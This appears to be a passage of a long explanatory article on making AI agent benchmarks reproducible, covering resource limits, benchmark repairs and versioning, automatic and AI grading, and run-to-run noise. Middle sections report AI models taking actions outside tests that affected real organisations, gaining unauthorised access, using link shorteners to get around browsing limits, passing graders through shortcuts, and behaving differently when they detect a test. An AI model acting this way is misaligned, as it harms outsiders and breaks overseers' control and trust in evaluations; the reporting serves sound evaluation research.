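| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the listed resources | 5.8% | – |
| 3 times the listed resources | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within chance (*p* = 0.40) |
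| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

A *p* of 0.40 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 40% of the time.

Giving agents up to about three times the listed resources mostly prevents crashes. The score barely changes, because most of the attempts that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fall by another 1.6 percentage points but the score rises by almost 4. Preventing crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. The other two or so points come from agents doing things that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing very large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

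One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data science packages. This works when the memory limit is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch using only what Python already includes, which works even under the tight limit. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model appears better at statistics.

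Both versions are legitimate tests. A tight limit rewards solutions that use few resources, while a generous one rewards agents that use the available resources well. Problems arise when two teams use different limits but report their results under the same test name.

The threefold figure is for this benchmark and shouldn't be applied to others without checking. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in its other models but varied in size, and it didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software projects, with 10 attempts at each. Giving the agents five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 percentage points, probably because these tasks need less memory.

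Anthropic advises distrusting leaderboard gaps of less than three points until both sides have documented and matched their configurations. It also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, perhaps because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. It hasn't measured this effect, but spreading the attempts over several days is an easy precaution.

### Deadlines and slow agents

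Time limits can matter more than memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a later version of Terminal-Bench ended in a timeout. They reran some of the agents with time limits up to 32 times as long.

With the normal time limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, the company's own coding tool, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold. With longer limits, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, but under the normal limits alone, this would have looked like a large gain in capability.

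A score under a tight deadline or token budget is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, so the tester should report how many attempts hit the limit. Speed may still be worth measuring, since customers don't like to wait.

### Repairing a benchmark

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted review and deliberate attempts to cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited the whole test, using AI agents to gather evidence and propose repairs, and people to decide which repairs to accept. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one:

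| Defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the grader disagree | 16 | The grader required a database file to stay unchanged to the last byte, but the instruction didn't mention this |
| Something outside the benchmark changed | 12 | A broken build left the grader without the right answer, so it accepted wrong ones |
| The limits or the set-up prevent a solution | 8 | Software that compiled many parts at once ran out of memory |

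The AI auditors helped but could not have done the job alone. The maintainers repaired 57% of the tasks the auditors flagged, and the auditors missed 29% of the tasks the maintainers repaired.

Version 2.1 contains the repairs. On five tasks, the average pass rate rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, and on one of these it rose from 5% to 80%. Agents had often solved these tasks before the repairs, but the grader had rejected their solutions. Other repairs lowered pass rates. The pass rate on the task with the broken build fell from 53% to 37% after its answer was restored.

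Across 19 agents, overall scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958. The old version was therefore good enough to tell strong agents from weak ones, but not to measure what share of such jobs an agent could do or to separate two agents with similar scores.

Two teams can also repair the same defect differently. The Chinese company Z.ai had already published a corrected version of 2.0. Where an instruction and a grader disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to describe what the grader checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution, because describing the checks gives the agent part of the answer. Both versions are fairer than the original, but they differ in difficulty.

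### What a version number tells the user

Terminal-Bench has changed quickly since then. Snorkel AI, a company that contributes tasks, lists the release dates and sizes:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks than the original set of 80 |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others repaired, limits recalibrated |

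A score means little without the version number. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers adopted Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare memory, processing power and time, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has a timeout of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The tester must be ready to pay for long runs, because five attempts at each of 66 tasks could take up to 2,640 hours of container time, although most attempts finish much sooner.

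The developers also introduced a numbering rule borrowed from software. A version has three numbers, such as 4.0.0, and the one that changes tells users what to do with their old results:

- **First number: rerun.** The agent faces something different, such as new tasks, reworded instructions, other tools or other resource limits. The old attempts no longer count.
- **Second number: regrade.** Only the grader has changed, perhaps because it was too strict. The agent's old work still counts, but the new grader has to mark it again.
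- **Third number: reuse.** The changes affect neither the agent's work nor the marking, as when someone corrects the documentation. The old scores stand.

Regrading takes far less computation than rerunning, because the agent doesn't have to repeat its work. But it is possible only if the tester has kept what the agent produced, not just the scores. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the agent's finished files out of its container and graded them in a separate one, so the files are available when the grader changes.

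The rule doesn't apply to older versions. Version 2.1 would have been called 3.0 under this rule, because the repairs changed instructions and memory limits. Snorkel AI now shows results for version 4.1, which should differ from 4.0 only in its grading if it follows the rule.

Terminal-Bench also lets users reuse old scores after a task's dependency is pinned (the exact version of a package it uses is fixed). That is safe if the old attempts used the pinned version. If the package changed between two teams' runs, their scores were never comparable, and users can't tell this from the new version number.

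The essay *every benchmark is broken* had called for small repair releases of this kind because models would need to be rerun only on the tasks that had changed. For version 2.1, that would have been 28 tasks instead of 89. Terminal-Bench now versions each task separately for this reason.

### Software and websites that change

Twelve of the defective tasks broke because a software package, online service or web page changed after the benchmark's release. If a task installs "the latest version" of a package, agents tested in May and November may get different versions.

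Like a model name, an image name can come to refer to a different version. A tag such as "python:3.12" can point to a new build after each security update, while a digest, a code calculated from the image's contents, always identifies the same build. Buchanan and colleagues recommend tying every task in a release to a digest. The tester should also keep a copy of the image, since a digest can't be used to download an image that the host has deleted.

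What the agent downloads while it works can still vary. In the Bayesian network task, an agent that installs a package gets whichever version the package server offers that day. To prevent this, a tester can run a local copy of the package server, frozen on a chosen date, and block access to the original.

The cheapest way to detect such changes is to rerun the reference solutions regularly. In the audit, every defect of this type broke the reference solution, whereas the cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had these defects. The check needs no language model, so it can run every night. It won't catch a change that makes a task easier, such as someone posting the answer online. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

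A tester could avoid most of these problems by cutting the agent off from the internet and giving it frozen copies of everything it needs. The copies make the test repeatable, but they make it less like real work, and they go out of date. An agent that is good at searching the web can't show it. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gave agents open internet access, on the grounds that agents show their abilities best with all their tools. It told them not to look for solutions to the tasks, an instruction that its developers call "surprisingly effective".

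More seriously, live access lets the agent affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that AISI ran with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

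In four other incidents, the testers didn't know that the agent was online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. It gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders. The protocol for these tests would have specified no internet access, so anyone who followed it correctly would have run a different test. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the container before the test starts is much easier.

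On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described milder cases on real websites. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and had used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer and should make them easier to repeat, but it also makes their results hard to compare with earlier ones. If an agent could search the web in September but not in November, a lower score in November may have nothing to do with the model.

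The score from the frozen version is usually the better one to publish as the main result, because another team can check it. Testers who also need to know how the agent performs on the real web can run a smaller live test, restrict what the agent can send out, and report the test dates.

### Shortcuts and recognisable tests

An agent takes a shortcut when it passes the grader without doing the task. It might find the expected answer in a file that the test's author forgot to remove, or alter the program that checks its work. An agent that can solve 40% of the tasks without shortcuts, and finds a shortcut on a tenth of the rest, would score 46%. Another team that has removed the shortcuts would get 40% and might think it had made a mistake.

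Running the agent and the grader in separate containers removes many opportunities for the agent to cheat. Before accepting a new task, Terminal-Bench also runs agents on it with instructions to cheat, which shows the task's author how it can be exploited. Neither measure replaces reading some of the successful attempts, especially those that finished suspiciously quickly.

A model may also detect that it is in a test, perhaps from made-up company names or a network with no other users. It may then hold back, or take risks it would avoid if the consequences seemed real. Either would make the score a poor guide to behaviour outside the test, and harder to reproduce, because a second team's environment may look more or less realistic. Transcripts sometimes contain remarks about being tested, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

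### A set-up error that the testers disclosed

Ordinary mistakes in the environment can change a result as much as shortcuts do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It also disclosed that a set-up error had given extra access at the start.

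If every model had the same extra access, the comparison between them still holds. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over such a network from the intended starting point is less certain, because nobody knows how much the extra access helped. Without the disclosure, a team that repeated the test on a correctly built network and got a lower success rate might blame its own scaffold or prompt.

If the designers of a test network don't plant a way in, they also have no reference solution. Until a model or a person has broken in, a model's failure could mean either that it is too weak or that the task is impossible. Another model's success showed that the task was possible, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures much more informative.

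### Exact resets without exact repeats

*SaaS-Bench*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), contains 106 office tasks on 23 real business programs, such as accounting and customer-management systems. The tester runs private copies of these programs, and the benchmark's software restores them to the same versions, settings and data before each task. Even in a perfectly controlled environment, however, an agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task.

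Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task and scored each attempt by the share of checks it passed, giving important checks more weight. The best of three attempts scored about eight points higher on average than a single attempt, so scores varied between attempts at the same task. If the scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so an eight-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about nine points.

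Some of that spread may come from the grading, since an AI judge marks the checks that fixed rules can't handle. Much of it probably comes from the agents, because many tasks take more than 100 steps. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 created a customer record under a person's name instead of the company's. It then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record, and lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of that first mistake.

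Resetting the environment between attempts is worthwhile because a file left behind by one attempt could otherwise change the next, and the tester couldn't separate that effect from the agent's own variation. Repeated attempts are still necessary, since resetting doesn't remove the agent's own variation.

### Calibrating the limits

A tester setting up a new environment, or moving an old one to different machines, can choose the limits as follows:

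1. Save each task's image and record its digest. Run the reference solution and the grader several times, and note the most memory, disk space and time they use. Repair any task on which the reference solution fails. Then run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task.
2. Guarantee at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed. Buchanan and colleagues used this margin so that a correct solution wouldn't fail by a hair.
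3. Run a capable agent on all the tasks with hard limits of, say, one, two, three and five times the guarantee, and once with no limit. Record the infrastructure errors and the score at each setting.
4. Choose a hard limit at which the errors have fallen sharply but the score is still within chance of the score at the guarantee. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this was about three times the listed resources.
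5. Give the agent far more time than it should need, and record when each success arrives. Set the timeout later than nearly all of them, unless speed is part of what the test measures.
6. Repeat the check with an agent that works differently. Limits that suit one that writes short programs may be too tight for one that installs large packages.

Step 4 needs many attempts, because in a small enough trial the difference between almost any two settings could be due to chance, and the tester could approve a limit that changes the score by several points. When publishing the result, the tester should give both memory numbers, the processor limit, the timeout, the type of machine, the number of containers running at once, and whether the agent knew its deadline.

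### Telling infrastructure failures from the agent's

A failed attempt probably belongs to the infrastructure if:

- the attempt ended before the agent's first command, because the container didn't start or a login failed;
- the model's host returned errors or empty responses;
- the system killed the container (often with exit code 137) during a brief rise in memory use;
- the reference solution now fails on the same task;
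- failures cluster on one machine or in one hour, and include tasks that the agent normally finds easy;
- every agent fails the task, including those that solve harder ones.

Running out of memory or time is harder to classify, because the agent may have caused it by choosing a wasteful method. Buchanan and colleagues count timeouts as the agent's own results and grade whatever it has produced by then. About 12% of these attempts pass. They excluded other infrastructure errors, which occurred in about 27% of all attempts, from their analysis of failures.

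Leaving out crashed attempts can distort the score. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed, 44 fail and 6 crash. Counting the crashes as failures gives 50%, while dropping them gives 53%. If the crashes happened mostly on hard tasks, 53% is too high. It is better to rerun a crashed attempt with the same settings if the cause clearly had nothing to do with the agent, and to count every other attempt as it stands. The tester should write this rule down before seeing any scores, and report how many attempts it affected.

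Even in a very small test, evaluators can face a choice about whether to count a run that an infrastructure problem stopped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs on AISI's network before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. AISI said the model solved the network "in every completed run", which excludes the twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would have given a success rate of 92%.

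## Grading answers automatically

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls the main difficulty in grading a model's answers the Key Problem. The same answer can take many forms. For example, a model could give Ana's 29 pencils as "two dozen and five". The best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested.

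Testers can restrict answers to a form that a simple rule or program can check, have a language model grade the answers, or pay people to grade them. Each kind of grader makes mistakes, and some can grade the same answer differently at different times.

### Matching rules

A matching rule, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer, always grades the same text the same way. It usually errs by marking correct answers wrong. Zheng and Hsu (2026) point out in *Grading the Grader* that the default rule in DSGym, a collection of data analysis tests, treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers.

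Zheng and Hsu ran a data analysis agent on 153 of these tasks and checked every result by hand. The agent had got 72 right and 81 wrong. They compared these verdicts with those of more forgiving graders, which allow small numerical differences:

| Grader | Right answers passed (of 72) | Wrong answers passed (of 81) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to the last number in the response | 19 | 0 | 12% |
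| Rule applied to numbers from the likeliest passage | 62 | 0 | 41% |
| AI judge for whatever the rule fails | 70 | 0 | 46% |

The true score was 47%, so a team using the crudest rule would have missed three quarters of the agent's successes. One person did all the checking and could see some of the automatic grades, which may make the graders look slightly more accurate than they are.

A looser grading rule accepts more right answers but can also accept more wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A rule that accepted any response containing the reference answer rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones. This kind of rule would accept "Ana has 36 pencils left, not 29" when the reference answer is 29.

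Rules work better in mathematics, where software can recognise many equivalent expressions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared three rule-based graders with GPT-4o on four sets of problems. The graders accepted almost none of the answers GPT-4o marked wrong and between 78% and 95% of those it marked right.

### Programs that test the answer

A program can grade code by running it. In SWE-bench, a bug fix passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. The agent never sees these tests, so a good solution can fail if the tests don't match the instructions, as can also happen on Terminal-Bench.

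OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asks for diagrams showing the type information in a program. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instructions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which an incorrect fix to a curve-fitting function passed its test. The function had to handle missing data, but the test covered only the case in which both the *x* and *y* values were missing.

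OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those. It chose problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, so the rate for the whole test is probably lower, but the roughly 82 flawed problems it found are already 16% of the test. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

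Adding tests catches more wrong solutions but can also reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used deliberately faulty fixes to find gaps in SWE-bench's tests, then wrote new tests to fill them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. The team first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required particular details of the reference solution. Some of the rejected fixes may therefore be correct.

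Test programs are nearly as repeatable as matching rules if their environment stays fixed. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 1,929 results from the archive of a self-improving coding agent and graded each solution six more times. Only two results varied between these runs, even though half of the runs had very little processing power. Another 23 consistently differed from the archived verdict. Seven of these followed a change in the list of required tests, and nine involved tests that needed a web address the new, isolated containers couldn't reach. Rebuilding the containers' images changed 16 verdicts, or 0.83%.

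None of this changed which version of the agent came first, but that version had a comfortable lead of 13 tasks out of 200.

Before changing a grader's environment, a tester should run several different accepted solutions in the new one, not just the reference solution. Ding and colleagues also tried an offline environment that contained only the software packages the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks they had picked for the trial, but 6 of 15 other accepted solutions failed because they needed different packages.

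### AI judges

An AI judge can recognise "two dozen and five" as 29 without a rule written for that phrasing. It is much more accurate when it has a reference answer to compare with. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues removed the options from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, had four models answer in their own words, and had people grade the responses. Recent judges given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Judges without it did much worse, and for two of the strongest, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct.

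The same pattern appeared on MATH, where software supplied the true grades. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with those grades was 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer. This is good evidence only for questions with a single right answer. The team had to drop more than half of the multiple-choice questions, mostly because they weren't specific enough without their options.

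Judges with a reference answer still make mistakes. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a model searched past conversations, reported finding nothing relevant, and gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The judge passed it, but the human graders disagreed. Judges also fail good work. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared a judging method with human grades on 1,000 proofs. The method passed 45 proofs that people had failed and failed 76 that people had passed. Graders can disagree about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

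Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks for agents, compared its judge with human annotators on 278 yes-or-no decisions. They agreed on 89.9%. The judge passed 71% and the annotators 73%, so they would agree about 60% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.75. The judge's passes were more reliable than its fails. Annotators confirmed 186 of 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of 80 fails (80%).

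The natural comparison for a judge's kappa is the kappa between human graders. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators graded 38 complete responses and agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.63, while the judge agreed with their majority at 0.70. But nearly all the judge's errors were failing responses that people had passed, and errors in one direction don't average out. On *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding details in crowded images, automatic grading gave a score of 47.3% and human grading gave 44.1% on the same 1,800 responses.

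Other tests are less sensitive to the choice of grader. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy on written answers stayed between 70.2% and 71.1% whichever grader marked them, and the models' ranking didn't change. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, mentions an AI grader with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. A grader that worked on one test may not work on another.

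### How a judge's errors move the score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, a true success rate of 60%. Judge A fails 10% of right answers and passes 5% of wrong ones, so it passes 540 + 20 = 560 answers, for a score of 56%. Judge B fails 2% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, so it passes 588 + 40 = 628, for a score of 62.8%. The scores differ by 6.8 points on identical outputs, even though judge A grades 92% of the answers correctly and judge B 94.8%.

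In general, if *θ* is the true success rate, *f* the share of right answers that the judge fails, and *g* the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

reported score = *θ*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *θ*)*g*

The size of the error depends on how good the model is:

| True success rate | Judge A reports | Judge B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

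Judge A overrates the weakest model and underrates the strongest, so adding the same number of points to every score wouldn't correct the scores. Judge A would still rank the three models correctly if *f* and *g* were the same for all of them, but they may not be. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the correlation between the judge's and experts' grades for whether the result was correct was 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by language models. A judge might also grade answers in one model's style more accurately than answers in another's.

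### Asking the same judge again

Because an AI judge is a language model, its verdicts can vary for all the reasons that a tested model's answers do. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for the task. For each judge, the figure was above 20% on eight tasks.

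Yagubyan stress-tested the judges by choosing pairs of answers that were close in quality, running the judges at a temperature of 1, and randomising the order of the answers, which some judges are sensitive to. Verdicts should vary much less when a judge checks a short answer against a reference. For close comparisons, though, one verdict isn't enough. It took 11 repeats, on average, for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

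Small fluctuations in individual verdicts mostly cancel out over a whole test. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had one judge grade 200 responses per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but adjacent models in the ranking often differed by about that much.

### Replacing the judge

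Updating a judge can change scores more than its random variation does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same 300 or so research proposals. The newer Qwen model gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than the older one did. The newer Gemma model scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than its predecessor did.

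The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each one, so a tester who read a few might not have noticed anything wrong. If a team had used the scores to select the best 30% of proposals, the update would have changed 59% of the selection. Part of that change was noise, because the older version was already inconsistent, but it was 14 percentage points larger than the change between repeated gradings by the same version. The new model worked normally on code reviews, so the failure was specific to this task. It also depended partly on the prompt's wording.

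Newer judges are not always stricter or better. In the same study, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but the newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax models on four sets of human judgements. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size gave a reliable improvement. The latest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one of the sets when the two answers swapped places.

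Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 judge calls before adopting a new version of the judge. The tester picks a few dozen examples from the same kind of task, including good and bad ones, and has both versions score them repeatedly. If the new judge gives a single score to most of the examples, the tester shouldn't use it. If it ranks them differently from the old judge, by more than the old judge's rankings vary between runs, the tester must keep the old judge or regrade everything with the new one. If the new scores are just higher or lower overall, converting between old and new scores may be enough. The thresholds are based on a handful of model updates, so a borderline result should be checked with a larger trial.

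### Making judged scores repeatable

The judge needs to be documented as carefully as the model under test: its exact version, prompt, rubric (the written grading criteria), settings, and the rule for handling verdicts the software can't read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. The software also hadn't saved the judges' raw responses, so nobody could later tell how many of the votes were real.

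An open-weight judge is safer than a commercial one because the tester can keep a copy. Chandak and colleagues found several that were good enough to compare answers with a reference. Narrow criteria also help. ShellBench breaks each task into short true-or-false statements, which leaves less open to interpretation than "score this response from 1 to 10".

Using several judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when their mistakes are identical. Yang and colleagues found that real judges are much closer to the second case. Polling their smallest judge once, three times and five times on one dataset gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. Mixing judges from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors were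 independent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests measuring how often the judges agree. The answers they disagree on are also good ones for a person to read.

The tester should keep every output, along with the judge's responses, so that answers can be regraded without running the agent again. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) did this with published SWE-bench solutions that had failed suspiciously strict tests. When the tests were relaxed, 64% or 72% of the solutions passed, depending on how the tests were changed. Similar loosening also let 32% pass on tasks that hadn't looked suspicious, so some of the newly passing solutions were probably wrong.

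### Correcting the score with human grades

A tester who has people grade a random sample of the answers can do more than check the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtracts it from the score. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the corrected score is

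*θ̂* = *p̂* − (1/*m*) Σⱼ (*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)

where *p̂* is the share of answers that the judge passes in the main set, *m* is the number of answers in a separate sample that both the judge and people grade, and *Ŷ*ⱼ and *Y*ⱼ are the judge's and the human verdicts on answer *j* (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail).

Suppose judge B passes 62.8% of 2,000 answers. People grade another 200 answers and pass 120. Judge B grades the same 200, failing two of those 120 and passing eight of the other 80, for a total of 126 passes. Its estimated bias is 6/200, or 3 percentage points, so its corrected score is 59.8%. Judge A would pass 112 of the same 200, so its estimated bias is −4 points and its score rises from 56% to 60%. After correction, two teams using different judges would report almost the same result.

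The judge's grades are still useful because they make the estimate more precise. The standard error of the corrected score is

√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *v*/*m* )

where *n* is the number of answers in the main set and *v* is the variance of the differences between the judge's and the human verdicts. For judge B, *v* is about 0.05, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The 200 human grades alone would give 3.5 points. To match the corrected score's precision without a judge, people would have to grade about 640 answers.

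The method can do worse than ignoring the judge when there are very few human grades, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 human grades. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they add little information. The sample of answers that people grade must also be random. If they grade only the answers that look doubtful, the judge will seem worse than it is and the correction will be wrong. Each model needs its own sample because a judge's errors can differ between models, and each new version of the judge needs a new sample too.

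### When people still have to grade

People have to supply the sample for any such correction. They are also needed for tasks such as writing a legal opinion or a business plan, which have many good answers and no reference to compare them with. OpenAI uses trained reviewers for GDPval, its test of professional work, and calls the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

Human grades vary too, because people get tired, read instructions differently and hold different standards. In BenGER, reviewers' highest and lowest grades for the same legal solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge's grades almost exactly matched the reviewers' mean on average, so replacing the judge with a single reviewer could have made the results less repeatable. Some responses are especially hard for people to grade consistently. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, agreement between annotators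 fell from 0.63 to 0.14 on responses that had been cut off before the end.

Prediction-powered inference treats the human grades as the truth, so if the graders are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high. At least two people should therefore grade the same sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester should report how often the graders agreed.

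## Deciding how many questions and runs are needed

A score can change by chance even when the model, prompt, environment and grader stay the same. The model may answer the same questions differently next time, and it might score higher or lower on another set of equally good questions. Testers can reduce this chance error by adding questions or by running each question more times, but adding runs may reduce it only slightly.

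For a model that answers *N* questions once each and gets a share *p* of them right, the typical chance error is

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* )

A model that gets 80% of 400 questions right has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

### Two kinds of noise

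Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Run-to-run noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Question-sampling noise comes from the tester having drawn these questions and not others. Their variances add up as in Romanou and colleagues' analysis of rewordings, with runs in place of wordings. If *p*ᵢ is the model's chance of getting question *i* right,

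*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ᵢ across questions (question sampling) + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) (run to run)

Suppose two models each score 60% on 100 questions. The first gets the same 60 right on every run, while the second has a 60% chance of getting each question right. A single run has a standard error of 4.9 points for both models. Repeating the test 100 times would reduce the second model's standard error to half a point, but the first model's would stay at 4.9.

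Whether question-sampling noise matters depends on the claim. In Wang's example of a driving test with public questions, only run-to-run noise matters if the aim is to pass that exact test. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all the questions that could have been in the set "generalized accuracy". Most people who quote a score want to describe the model's general ability, so they need the wider error bar that includes question-sampling noise.

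### Ten runs of the same agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of run-to-run noise in agents. The study covered three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the highest and lowest of a combination's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single run of Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%.

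For the reasons described earlier, setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation between runs for any of the six agents. For one agent it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but this could be chance, because ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about 25%. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also scored 11 points lower at temperature zero in the simpler scaffold, nano-agent.

Even at temperature zero, a small difference in wording can lead to a different result. In two runs, Qwen3-32B was fixing a fault in the web framework Django, and its first 93 tokens were identical. In one run it then set out to "search" for the faulty code, looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other it set out to "check" the source code, searched a whole directory and solved the task.

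### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also allow two other scores. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a tester makes *m* attempts at each task and *c*ᵢ of them succeed on task *i*, the estimates are

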